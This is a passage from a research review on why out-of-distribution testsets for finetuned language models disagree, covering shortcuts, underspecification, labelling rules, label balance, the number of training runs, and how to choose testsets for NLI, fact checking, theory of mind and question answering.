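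The scored examples were new, so these gains can't be due to luck in picking the highest score. But the two parts of HANS share their templates, so the gains may not extend to other kinds of sentences. Scores also still varied between runs under the better rule. The standard deviation barely changed on HANS, from 1.57 to 1.51, and rose from 0.88 to 2.70 on a Stress Test set about word overlap. Zhou and colleagues warn that such sets are easy to overfit, and advise against using scores on them as benchmark results.

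This kind of choice requires very little OOD data. Mosbach and colleagues found that, during training, OPT 13B's accuracy on 50 random examples had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy on the full testset. The correlation is probably this high because the HANS examples are so similar to one another. A developer with 50 labelled examples from the setting where the model will be used should therefore consider using them to choose a checkpoint. For a researcher, even a brief look at part of a testset can compromise the score on the rest.

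A checkpoint chosen on HANS can still be tested fairly on PAWS or SciTail, provided that nobody used those sets to make choices. If the claim is about generalisation to all of these sets, it is safer to choose the checkpoint by in-domain accuracy, even though this often misses the one that generalises best. Zhou and colleagues found that, during training, MNLI accuracy correlated only weakly with accuracy on most of the other sets. Researchers should also fix the selection rule before they see any OOD scores, because trying each rule and keeping the best result is another way of choosing on the testset.

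### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model really does better on testset A than on testset B, or whether the gap is due to luck in training. Each run gives one difference between the two scores. If s is the standard deviation of these differences over n runs, the 95% margin of error of the average difference is

t × s / √n

where t is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten.

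The MNLI-trained OLMo2 32B scores 81.8 ± 24.8 on SNLI and 61.5 ± 7.4 on HANS, a gap of 20.3 points. The published figures don't show whether the same runs did well on both. If the scores are uncorrelated, the gap's standard deviation s is √(24.8² + 7.4²) = 25.9 and the margin of error is 64 points. If they are perfectly correlated, s is 24.8 − 7.4 = 17.4 and the margin is 43 points. Both margins are larger than the gap, so three runs can't show that this model does better on SNLI than on HANS.

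Three runs are enough when the gap is large and the scores are fairly steady. The SNLI-trained OPT 30B scores 86.0 ± 3.9 on MNLI and 49.7 ± 4.1 on PAWS, a gap of 36.3 points. Even in the worst case, where one score always falls when the other rises, s is 8.0 and the margin is 20 points, well below the gap.

The next table gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level.

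| Size of the real gap | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 2 × s | 5 |
| s | 10 |
| s / 2 | 34 |
| s / 4 | 128 |

If OLMo2 32B's true gap is about 20 points, confirming it would take between 8 runs, if the scores move together, and 15, if they are unrelated. For a steadier model with s = 5, ten runs can detect a gap of 5 points.

Comparing two models is harder because their runs are separate, so the luck in one model's score can't cancel the luck in the other's. On the lexical overlap examples where the shortcut fails, BERT's score has a standard deviation of 12 points across runs. If two models vary this much and each has only one run, their scores have to differ by about 33 points before luck is unlikely to explain the gap.

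These calculations assume that scores cluster around an average, which is doubtful when a run can fail outright, as one of OLMo2's apparently did. If one run in ten fails, three runs will include no failure 73% of the time, and ten runs will include none 35% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Few teams can train a 32-billion-parameter model that many times, but they can publish the score of every run, so that readers can see a failure directly instead of having to infer it from an average and a spread.

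## Why do testsets for the same task disagree?

Averaging scores over enough training runs removes the effect of random variation between runs, but it probably wouldn't make SciTail and PAWS agree about OPT and OLMo2. Some of the disagreement between testsets comes from what the models learned, and some from how people built and labelled the testsets.

### Each testset breaks different shortcuts

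HANS and PAWS both contain pairs that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment does badly on both. Neither is much use for detecting whether a model relies on cues in the hypothesis alone.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, searched the SNLI and MNLI training sets for such cues. They counted how often each word or short pattern b in a hypothesis came with each label l, and kept the pattern if

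p(l | b) = count(b, l) / count(b)

was above a threshold. In SNLI, "Nobody" comes with contradiction 99.7% of the time, and "outdoors" with entailment 78.8% of the time. A classifier that used only these patterns and never saw the premise got 64.4% on SNLI, where always giving the most common label gets 34.3%. The cues are weaker in MNLI, where the same two figures are 52.9% and 35.4%.

The team then picked out easy test pairs, in which every pattern in the hypothesis points to the right label, and hard ones, in which every pattern points to a wrong label. One hard premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat. It entails "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat", although "no" usually appears in hypotheses labelled contradiction and "his way" in those labelled neutral. These are the accuracies, in percent, of three models,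 each tested on the corpus it was trained on. InferSent is an older model that encodes the two sentences separately.

| Model | SNLI: all | SNLI: easy | SNLI: hard | MNLI: all | MNLI: easy | MNLI: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 | 70.4 | 92.7 | 54.4 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 98.2 | 71.2 | 83.4 | 95.2 | 75.0 |
| RoBERTa | 91.7 | 98.9 | 75.8 | 87.2 | 96.5 | 81.4 |

The hard pairs may be difficult for other reasons too, since their hypotheses are unusual for their labels. Retraining gives better evidence of what causes the gap. When Liu and colleagues removed SNLI training pairs with strong patterns, ESIM got 68.8% on the hard pairs and 88.2% on the easy pairs, compared with 64.2% and 97.2% after training on a random sample of the same size. At least part of the gap therefore comes from the patterns.

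HANS hypotheses contain few of these cues, so HANS can't reveal this shortcut. The hard pairs reveal little about word overlap, because they come from ordinary SNLI and MNLI data, and few MNLI pairs contradict the overlap rule.

Some shortcuts use both sentences without depending on overlap. In *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) tested whether models rely on the label that a pair of words usually has in SNLI. They took contradictions with a pair of opposites, such as "sunset" in the premise and "sunrise" in the hypothesis, and swapped the two words, which leaves the label unchanged. ESIM got 93.3% of the swapped examples right, but only 68.1% of those where the word pair's usual label didn't match the correct one. In the same comparison, ESIM's accuracy didn't drop for swapped pairs like "footbridge" and "bridge", where one word is a kind of the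 other, so this shortcut doesn't explain all of the model's errors.

Testsets can also agree only because they share a shortcut with the training data, as *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (2025) found in question answering.

### The training data allow many solutions

Two models trained on the same data can rely on different shortcuts. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models with equally good in-domain accuracy. The procedure doesn't favour the models that do well outside that domain, so arbitrary details such as the random seed can determine which model it produces.

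They contrast this with structural failure, where a model needs a spurious feature to get the best in-domain score. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. A structural failure should appear in every copy of a model, whereas underspecification makes the copies differ. The hundred copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues finetuned show both patterns. All of them failed on passive sentences, but they differed widely on pairs with subject and object swapped. (The failure on passives could also come from the pretraining that all the copies share.)

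A small invented example shows how underspecification makes testsets disagree. Suppose that three features are all +1 for every entailment in the training data and −1 for everything else. One feature, c, reflects the real inference, while a and b are shortcuts. A model adds them up with positive weights that sum to 1,

score = w_c × c + w_a × a + w_b × b,

and answers "entailment" if the score is positive. In training the three features always agree, so any choice of weights gives 100% accuracy. On a testset where only a points the wrong way, the score of an entailment is 1 − 2w_a, which is positive only if w_a is below 0.5. A testset that breaks only b requires w_b to be below 0.5.

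Two models with identical in-domain accuracy can rank in opposite orders on two testsets. A model with w_a = 0.6 and w_b = 0.1 fails the first testset completely and passes the second, while a model with w_a = 0.1 and w_b = 0.6 does the opposite.

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, found something similar inside a single finetuned BERT. They switched off half of its components, mainly attention heads (which relate words to one another), choosing which to keep so that its predictions on MNLI changed as little as possible. Repeating this with 12 random seeds gave 12 subnetworks, all within about 3 points of the full model's accuracy on MNLI. On HANS pairs where the shortcut fails and the hypothesis is a clause from an "if" sentence, their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%.

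Some subnetworks had partly dropped one shortcut but kept another. One scored 50.2% on the "if" pairs but 19.5% on pairs with subject and object swapped, while another scored 18.0% and 41.4%. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar variation on PAWS with a BERT model finetuned to detect paraphrases among Quora questions.

Nine attention heads appeared in all 12 subnetworks, and also in sparser subnetworks that failed on almost every HANS category. Four of the nine link words that occur in both sentences. Removing these four would not fix the overlap shortcut, because the model can't handle overlapping words correctly without them. Removing one of the nine lowered the full model's accuracy on swapped subjects and objects from 86.7% to 45.4%, but lowered its MNLI accuracy only from 83.3% to 82.9%.

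Pruning produced these subnetworks, so they show that very different solutions fit MNLI about equally well, but they don't show how often ordinary finetuning would produce each one. Bhaskar and colleagues also saw the effect in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but warn that models with 7 billion parameters or more may behave differently.

### Testsets apply different labelling rules

A model can correctly apply the rule it learned and still lose points because the testset follows a different rule. One such case is the child on the leaf-covered road, which is a contradiction under SNLI's conventions but neutral under SICK's. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis partly blame the datasets for the poor transfer they found, and argue that none of them covers the nuances of NLI well enough.

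People also disagree when they follow the same instructions. ChaosNLI, a dataset with labels from 100 people for each NLI pair, shows this. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng et al., 2024) notes that most disagreements are between entailment and neutral or between neutral and contradiction, and few are between entailment and contradiction. If 60 people choose entailment and 40 choose neutral, the majority label is entailment, and a model that answers "neutral" is marked wrong even though 40 of the 100 people chose the same label.

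Chen and colleagues also tested whether training on this disagreement helps models. On the three rounds of ANLI, a RoBERTa model finetuned on MNLI's ordinary labels scored 0.29, 0.26 and 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version trained on ChaosNLI's label distributions scored 0.36, 0.33 and 0.34. The second model scored higher in every round, but all the scores are poor, so disagreement can't be the main reason ANLI is hard.

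Boglioni and colleagues removed the neutral examples because datasets differ in their annotation policies. Most disputes in ChaosNLI involve the neutral label, which suggests that this was sensible. Removing neutral examples would also take the pair about the leaves out of SICK.

But the filter uses a pair's final label, so it keeps pairs with a 60–40 split between entailment and neutral, as well as the neutral pairs in HANS, RTE and WNLI.

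Removing neutral examples from the training data avoids some conflicts between labelling rules, but it also makes the data more underspecified. A model can then draw the line between "Yes" and "No" anywhere between entailment and contradiction. One copy may answer "Yes" to most neutral pairs and another "No", with the same in-domain accuracy. On HANS, many of the pairs where the shortcuts fail are neutral, so the two copies could get very different scores.

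### Label balance and format

The share of each label in a testset can raise or lower a score regardless of a model's ability. Suppose that a fraction p of the pairs are entailments, and that a model answers "Yes" to a fraction y of them at random, without regard to their content. Its expected accuracy is

p × y + (1 − p) × (1 − y)

The table shows this accuracy, in percent, for three testsets. Bhaskar and colleagues count 12,663 pairs in PAWS-QQP, the Quora part of PAWS, of which 8,696 aren't paraphrases. Paraphrases count as entailments here.

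| "Yes" answers | HANS (50% entailment) | WNLI test set (35%) | PAWS-QQP (31%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 65 | 69 |
| 10% | 50 | 62 | 65 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 50 | 38 | 35 |
| 100% | 50 | 35 | 31 |

Boglioni and colleagues give a chance level of 50% for every testset, which is right for coin flips but not for a model that prefers one answer. On PAWS-QQP, guessing "Yes" 60% of the time would score 46.3%, the same as OPT 2.7B's PAWS score after MNLI training. Always answering "No" would score 68.7%, more than the 66.9% of OLMo2 32B, the best MNLI-trained model on PAWS in the preprint. Boglioni and colleagues don't specify which part of PAWS they used or how many pairs have each label. If the labels are split more evenly than in PAWS-QQP, a preference for one answer affects the score less.

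Label balance might explain why SciTail and PAWS rank the models so differently. SciTail's only labels are entailment and neutral, so if the team removed the neutral pairs here too, only entailments were left. Accuracy on SciTail would then be the share of "Yes" answers, 75% for OPT 30B and 54% for OLMo2 32B after MNLI training. A model that rarely answers "Yes" would do badly on SciTail but could do well on PAWS, where many of the right answers are "No". This is a guess about how the team prepared the data, but publishing the accuracy for each label would show whether it is right.

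Averaging a model's accuracies on the two labels removes the advantage of always giving one answer, because a model that does so always gets 50%. *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) reports this average for HANS.

Format can matter even when the meaning and the label stay the same. The Stress Test adds empty phrases to MNLI pairs. Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) used it in *Beyond Accuracy* to test a BERT that scored 84.3% on MNLI. Repeating "and true is true" five times at the end of the premise lowered accuracy only to 82.3%, so extra length did little harm. Accuracy fell to 59.0% with a phrase of this kind at the end of the hypothesis, and to 56.0% with "and false is not true". The word "not" may explain part of the last drop, since it is a common cue for contradiction.

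### What accuracy hides

Delbari and Pilehvar argue that low accuracy on an OOD testset doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. In the models they studied, an encoder turns each sentence pair into a vector, and a small classifier labels the pair according to where the vector lies. Accuracy can therefore be low even when the encoder separates entailments from non-entailments, if the classifier's boundary is in the wrong place.

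To test this, they froze the finetuned encoder and trained a new linear classifier on labelled examples from each testset. They scored the classifier on held-out examples, and repeated the procedure with shuffled labels to see how well it could do by chance. These are the results, in percent, for BERT finetuned on MNLI.

| Testset | Original classifier | New linear classifier | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
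| MNLI | 84.4 | 82.4 | 48.0 |
| HANS | 65.0 | 95.6 | 56.2 |
| Stress Test, numbers | 42.6 | 97.4 | 51.5 |
| SICK | 56.4 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| Stress Test, negation | 56.0 | 80.1 | 47.9 |

The new classifier also nearly removed the difference between training runs. Two copies of BERT that got 67.6% and 52.8% on HANS reached 95.5% and 95.0% with it. Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the instability comes from the original classifier, which starts from random weights. That can't be the whole explanation for Boglioni and colleagues' models, because their finetuning method adds no classifier.

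PAWS gave a very different result. With a BERT finetuned on Quora paraphrases, the new classifier got 61.4%, barely above the 57.2% for shuffled labels. Although HANS and PAWS both target word overlap, BERT's encoder seems to separate the two classes in HANS but not in PAWS.

The 95.6% result on HANS is less impressive than it looks. HANS pairs come from templates, so a new classifier could learn which templates go with which label without using any knowledge of inference. Shuffling the labels of individual pairs doesn't rule this out. But the new classifier did better on HANS when BERT had been finetuned on more of MNLI, so finetuning evidently contributed something. The paper also acknowledges that this kind of separation may be too simple a measure of what a model knows.

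Delbari and Pilehvar also tested the overlap explanation directly, by finetuning BERT on MNLI pairs selected so that the three labels were equally common at every level of word overlap. Accuracy rose from 32.4% to 48.8% on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, but fell from 97.7% to 79.1% on the pairs where they work. Overall accuracy fell from 65.0% to 63.9%. They take this as evidence that overlap isn't the main cause of the errors.

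The results on the two halves suggest a more mixed conclusion. Before balancing, BERT answered "entailment" for 97.7% of the true entailments and 67.6% of the other pairs, a difference of 30.1 points. Afterwards the figures were 79.1% and 51.2%, a difference of 27.9. Balancing made BERT answer "entailment" less often, so overlap did affect its answers. But BERT got no better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The balanced training set was also smaller, with 235,000 pairs instead of 392,000, which may have hurt BERT's performance.

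### Which causes count against the model?

Relying on a shortcut is a flaw in the model, at least for anyone whose own data will include cases where the shortcut fails. Underspecification is a problem with the training procedure, because a bad HANS score may be accurate for the model that got it even though another model trained the same way might have done much better.

A different labelling rule or an uneven mix of labels is a problem with the testset, or with how researchers scored it. Researchers can check for a different rule by relabelling a sample of the testset under the training set's instructions, and for an uneven mix by looking at accuracy on each label separately.

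When a classifier's decision boundary is in the wrong place for a testset, it is harder to tell whether the model or the testset is responsible. The user gets wrong answers whatever the encoder has learned, but a developer with labelled examples from the new setting may be able to correct them by retraining only the classifier. SICK's labelling rule probably explains much of its low scores, because a classifier trained on SICK's own labels recovers most of the lost accuracy. BERT's failure on PAWS reflects a weakness in the model, since retraining the classifier barely helped. OPT's scores on PAWS can't be attributed to either the model or the testset until someone publishes them separately for each label.

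## Does the problem appear in other tasks and in newer models?

Much of the evidence so far comes from Boglioni and colleagues, who tested only NLI, using models of at most 32 billion parameters finetuned on at most 128 examples. Sun and colleagues found similar disagreement between testsets in semantic parsing, but in older models. Work on fact checking, mathematics and social reasoning suggests that the problem isn't limited to NLI, although one large study of NLI and reading comprehension found that testsets agreed closely.

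### Fact checking and hallucination detection

In fact checking, a model decides whether evidence supports a claim. In hallucination detection, it decides whether a document supports a machine-written summary. Both tasks fit the NLI format, with the evidence or document as the premise. Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) used this format in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* to test finetuned models on 19 OOD datasets. The models also had to explain each answer in about a sentence, which researchers call self-rationalisation.

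The team finetuned versions of T5-Large and OLMo-7B on either e-SNLI or e-FEVER. e-SNLI is SNLI with human-written explanations, and e-FEVER is a fact-checking dataset with explanations from GPT-3. The table compares four of the resulting models. The two T5 models were finetuned on all the training data, and the two OLMo models were finetuned on 128 examples per label.

The label scores are macro F1, in percent. F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives a label) and recall (the share of that label's examples it finds). Macro F1 averages this over the labels, so a model gains little by always giving the most common one. The explanation scores, multiplied by 100 here, come from another model that predicts whether people would accept an explanation.

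| | T5, e-SNLI | T5, e-FEVER | OLMo, e-SNLI | OLMo, e-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels: NLI (9 sets) | 58.4 | 55.7 | 55.0 | 61.0 |
| Labels: fact checking (6 sets) | 55.6 | 58.4 | 55.2 | 64.2 |
| Labels: hallucination detection (4 sets) | 52.8 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 66.8 |
| Labels: all 19 sets | 56.3 | 56.9 | 55.7 | 63.2 |
| Explanations: all 19 sets | 34.3 | 19.1 | 30.3 | 30.7 |

On average, T5 does better on NLI when finetuned on e-SNLI and better on the other two tasks when finetuned on e-FEVER. Results on individual testsets vary far more than these averages suggest. The e-FEVER model leads by 20.3 points on SICK and trails by 31.0 on MPE, although both are NLI sets that use image captions. It is ahead on five of the nine NLI sets, so e-SNLI's higher NLI average comes from a few large gaps. A researcher who used only one testset could have concluded that either training set was better.

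For OLMo, e-FEVER is better on 17 of the 19 testsets, so almost any single testset would have led to the same choice. Testing only on HANS would have led to opposite choices for the two models, since e-SNLI is 14.9 points ahead there for T5 and e-FEVER is 14.2 points ahead for OLMo.

Each column shows results for a single finetuned model, so chance variation in training may explain part of these gaps. The team also chose two of the four models, T5 with e-SNLI and OLMo with e-FEVER, because they did best on these same testsets, which favours them over the other two.

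OLMo with e-FEVER had the highest label accuracy and T5 with e-SNLI had the best explanation scores, although the two measures tended to rise together across all the models. The explanation scorer was trained partly on SNLI data, which may favour e-SNLI. On three of the testsets, Yang and colleagues also asked people to rate explanations of correct answers. They too gave T5 with e-SNLI the highest rating, 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they rated T5 with e-FEVER slightly above OLMo with e-FEVER (0.65 and 0.64), while T5 with e-FEVER had the lowest automatic score of the four.

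### Two older studies with opposite conclusions

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) finetuned 19 models on eight GLUE tasks and tested them on 15 OOD datasets. The models lost 20% of their in-domain score on average. ELECTRA-large, the best overall, fell from 89.2 in-domain to 74.6 OOD, compared with 80.1 OOD for human annotators.

ELECTRA-large led on only four of the eight tasks, T5-large on three and XLNet-large on one. Each task has its own training data, and the main results average the testsets within a task, so this split doesn't show that testsets for the same task disagree. Paraphrase detection is a closer comparison because the benchmark includes it twice, with different training sets. T5-small ranks second of the 19 models after training on MRPC but 13th after training on QQP. The testsets also differ slightly, because each dataset serves as a testset for the other.

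Dutt, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Generalizability of Pretrained Language Models across Multiple Dimensions*, found much more agreement. They finetuned two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, OPT and T5 with three methods and three random seeds, which gave 72 models per task. For NLI, they trained on SNLI and evaluated on nine other testsets. For reading comprehension, they trained on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a Wikipedia passage, and evaluated on four others.

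Dutt and colleagues compared rankings with Spearman's ρ, which is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. ρ was at least 0.67 for every pair of NLI sets and at least 0.75 for every pair of reading comprehension sets. If scores are normally distributed, a ρ of 0.67 corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.5, so even the worst pair agrees better than the average pair in Boglioni and colleagues' results, where the average τ is 0.27. Dutt and colleagues conclude that a model that generalises well in one way usually does so in others.

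Shared sources could have raised the agreement. Four of the nine NLI testsets derive from SNLI and three from MNLI, although HANS, which derives from neither, still has a ρ of at least 0.69 with every other set. The wide range in model quality could also have raised it. On SQuAD itself, the models' F1 ranges from 24.7 to 94.6, and Perlitz and colleagues found that such a range makes benchmarks agree more. But this isn't the whole explanation either, because the lowest ρ, between two sets that test new combinations of familiar parts, is 0.71 when recalculated from the published averages of the eight fully finetuned NLI models alone.

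The most important reason is probably in-domain accuracy, which the study didn't control for. The ranking on SNLI correlates with the ranking on each of the other NLI sets, with ρ between 0.74 and 0.99, so a researcher could have got much of the ranking from SNLI alone.

One testset would have been enough here to separate good models from bad ones, but not to choose between the best two. T5-large beats RoBERTa-large by 2.3 points on one half of MNLI and loses to it by 2.1 on HANS. Yang and colleagues point out that T5's pretraining included MNLI, which may have given it an advantage. Dutt and colleagues report an exception in which T5 models with lightweight finetuning did better on other NLI sets than models that had beaten them on SNLI. T5's pretraining would help to explain this if they used the same version.

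### Easy and hard questions from one benchmark

Two testsets can give conflicting results even when they come from the same benchmark. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) split six benchmarks by difficulty, finetuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others.

To measure difficulty, they collected the published answers of more than 4,000 models on each benchmark and fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each model j an ability θⱼ and each question i a difficulty βᵢ, and the probability of a correct answer is

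P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θⱼ − βᵢ)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%. The team sorted the questions by difficulty, split each benchmark into ten equal bins, and finetuned seven models on each bin separately. The models came from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families and had between 1 and 14 billion parameters.

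Finetuning helped most on bins similar in difficulty to the training questions. The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below the model's score before finetuning. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, after training on the easiest questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, did well on the easiest bins, but its performance dropped from the sixth bin up. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins made the same model worse at easy questions. A researcher with one testset could therefore have concluded that finetuning generalises or that it does harm, depending on how hard the test questions were.

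The results also depend on the benchmark. On ARC, a set of school science questions, finetuning on one bin made almost no difference to performance on the others. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, it helped the Qwen models moderately but mostly didn't help the Llama models.

Researchers can't easily avoid this by reading the questions, because how hard a question is for people doesn't reliably predict how hard it is for models. The number of reasoning steps correlates with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. Kordi and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a model that does well on very hard benchmarks can also answer easier questions.

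Some of the individual results are noisy. The smallest benchmark has 756 questions, or about 76 per bin, so an accuracy near 50% in one bin has a standard error of almost 6 points. The pattern across many bins and models is better evidence than any one score.

### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tried to teach it to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model using reinforcement learning instead of supervised finetuning. Supervised finetuning trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. In this study, the model wrote eight attempts at each question, and training made attempts with the right final answer more likely.

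HiToM, FANToM and ExploreToM provided the training data, and OpenToM was used only for testing. HiToM has template-based stories in which people move objects between rooms. A first-order question asks where Anna thinks an object is, a second-order question asks where Anna thinks Ben thinks it is, and so on. The model trained on orders one to three, and fourth-order questions tested it on harder reasoning. FANToM uses conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM uses stories designed to be difficult for models.

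The table shows percent accuracy before training and after training on each dataset alone.

| Test | Before | HiToM | FANToM | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM, fourth order | 34.2 | 94.2 | 30.8 | 22.5 |
| FANToM, two-way questions | 27.0 | 18.5 | 91.5 | 14.5 |
| FANToM, list questions | 43.0 | 45.8 | 40.9 | 43.2 |
| ExploreToM | 57.5 | 56.9 | 54.4 | 85.1 |
| OpenToM | 59.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 60.0 |

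After HiToM training, the model gained 60 points on fourth-order questions, which require harder reasoning than it had practised, but barely improved on OpenToM, so judging its generalisation from either test alone would have been misleading. FANToM training didn't even carry over to list questions about the same kind of conversation, such as naming everyone who knows a certain fact.

Sarangi and Salam suspect that the model exploited patterns in HiToM's templates. The model's accuracy rose from 73.3% on first-order questions to 94.2% on fourth-order ones, although the more complex questions should be harder. They didn't identify the pattern, but *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, supports their suspicion. It reports that shortcuts alone can give up to 99% accuracy on some theory-of-mind tasks, and that questions about beliefs are especially vulnerable to them.

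*TOM-RL* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion to Sarangi and Salam from similar training, claiming robust generalisation to unseen datasets. Its 7-billion-parameter model scores 84.5% on HiToM, close to the 82.9% of their HiToM-trained model. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to run both models on the same unseen tests.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

Chu and colleagues (2025) popularised the claim that supervised finetuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that they used synthetic tasks and fairly short training, and that other comparisons used small or early models.

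The same paper distinguishes between testing whether a model keeps abilities it already had and testing whether it gains new ones. This matters when choosing a testset because both are called generalisation, yet a method could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that Huan and colleagues found that models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning improved on other reasoning tasks and on tasks that need little reasoning. Models with supervised finetuning often got worse on tasks that need little reasoning. A team that tested only on reasoning tasks could have missed that loss.

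More recent papers attribute much of the difference to training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* argues that ordinary supervised finetuning can match or beat reinforcement learning if the data are suitable. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared the two methods on Qwen models. Supervised finetuning generalised as well as reinforcement learning when both used the same total number of rollouts (attempted solutions that a model generates for training), and better when the mix of data was also improved.

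These papers show that the winner depends on the training data and budget. They are weaker evidence that it depends on the testset, because an overall result doesn't show whether two models change rank between testsets. Checking that requires separate scores for each testset.

### Frontier models

None of the studies here finetuned a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). No public study seems to have finetuned such a model on one task and compared its results on several OOD testsets, although one could easily have gone unnoticed.

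Such a study would also be hard to interpret, because a testset is out of distribution only relative to what a model has seen, and the makers of frontier models rarely disclose their pretraining data. Yang and colleagues chose T5 and OLMo partly because their pretraining data are public. *GLUE-X* notes that it is still unclear how to define OOD generalisation for models whose data are secret.

There is some evidence that newer training methods make models less fragile. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning are more robust on theory-of-mind tests than the models they were trained from. It also finds that models in general do much better on these tests than they did two years earlier. But it doesn't finetune a model on one theory-of-mind dataset and test it on several others, as Sarangi and Salam did,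 so it can't show whether narrow finetuning would still give such uneven results in a stronger model.

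## Which testsets should be chosen, and can one good testset be enough?

Testing on many datasets takes time, and one well-chosen testset might work just as well. The best evidence for this comes from question answering, where Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared how well OOD testsets identify models that rely on shortcuts, in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* Some testsets did this well, and others hardly at all.

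### Ranking models by their shortcuts

The models in this study answer a question by picking a phrase from a passage. There were ten of them, all finetuned on SQuAD. Five were among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, and the team trained the other five. They ranked the models by accuracy on five OOD testsets, and again by how much the models relied on five shortcuts known from earlier work:

- **Question-word distance:** pick a phrase close to words from the question.
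- **Shared words:** pick a phrase that contains words from the question.
- **Keyword match:** pick a phrase that shares rare words with the question.
- **Entity match:** pick the first name of the right type, such as a person for a "Who" question.
- **Answer length:** pick a phrase of a particular length.

The measure of reliance comes from *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2024). It splits SQuAD's own validation questions into those that the shortcut can solve and those that it can't, and compares a model's accuracy on the two parts:

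reliance = (accuracy where it works − accuracy where it fails) / accuracy where it works

A model that scores 90% on the first part and 81% on the second has a reliance of 10%. Average reliance over the five shortcuts ranged from 3.6% for ELECTRA-large to 7.2% for BERT-base.

The table shows how well each accuracy ranking agrees with the reliance ranking. It also lists the most accurate model on each testset and that model's average reliance.

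| Ranking by accuracy on | τ with reliance ranking | Top model | Its reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | DeBERTa-v3-large | 4.1% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | DeBERTa-v3-large | 4.1% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | T5-large | 4.7% |
| SQuAD (in-domain) | 0.70 | ELECTRA-large and DeBERTa-v3-large (tied) | 3.6% and 4.1% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | ELECTRA-large | 3.6% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | T5-large | 4.7% |

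The τ values come from a figure in the published paper. A table in the same paper gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, but recalculating from the published ranks gives 0.81 and 0.76.

Ranking by average performance gives a τ of 0.76, which falls to 0.72 when SQuAD is left out of the average. TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA each do better alone than the average of all five OOD testsets, because that average includes the two poor ones. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that a large collection of testsets need not be better than an informed choice of one.

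### Finding the good testset takes several

The team could make an informed choice only because it had already tested ten models on all five testsets. A researcher picking one at random would have had a 40% chance of getting SearchQA or NaturalQuestions, which were less informative than in-domain accuracy.

It's hard to tell in advance which testsets those are. The best testset isn't the one that makes the best training data. When the team finetuned RoBERTa-large on each dataset in turn, average reliance on shortcuts was 15.3% after training on TriviaQA and 3.2% after training on SQuAD. Mikula and colleagues also found that models trained on the datasets used for OOD tests depend on such shortcuts about as much as the in-domain model does. Only an unusual format seemed to distinguish the two poor testsets. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections, and NaturalQuestions' passages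 contain references. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that scores on these sets mostly reflect how well a model handles the format.

The results also don't show that TriviaQA is better than in-domain accuracy on SQuAD. Of the 45 pairs of models, the TriviaQA ranking reverses four relative to the reliance ranking, and the SQuAD ranking reverses six. That difference of two pairs could easily change with other models or training runs. The gap between TriviaQA and SearchQA is much larger.

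A testset with a high τ can still rank the wrong model first. ELECTRA-large relies least on shortcuts, but it ranks first on only one OOD testset, SearchQA. NewsQA ranks T5-large first, though its average reliance on shortcuts is 29% higher than ELECTRA-large's according to the published scores (the paper's text gives 23%).

This way of judging testsets is also limited. TriviaQA's high τ mostly reflects question-word distance, for which τ is 0.78, compared with only 0.29 for answer length. Štefánik and colleagues name the small number of known shortcuts as their main limitation. They didn't extend the study to NLI because they found only three known shortcuts there, the ones HANS was built to test.

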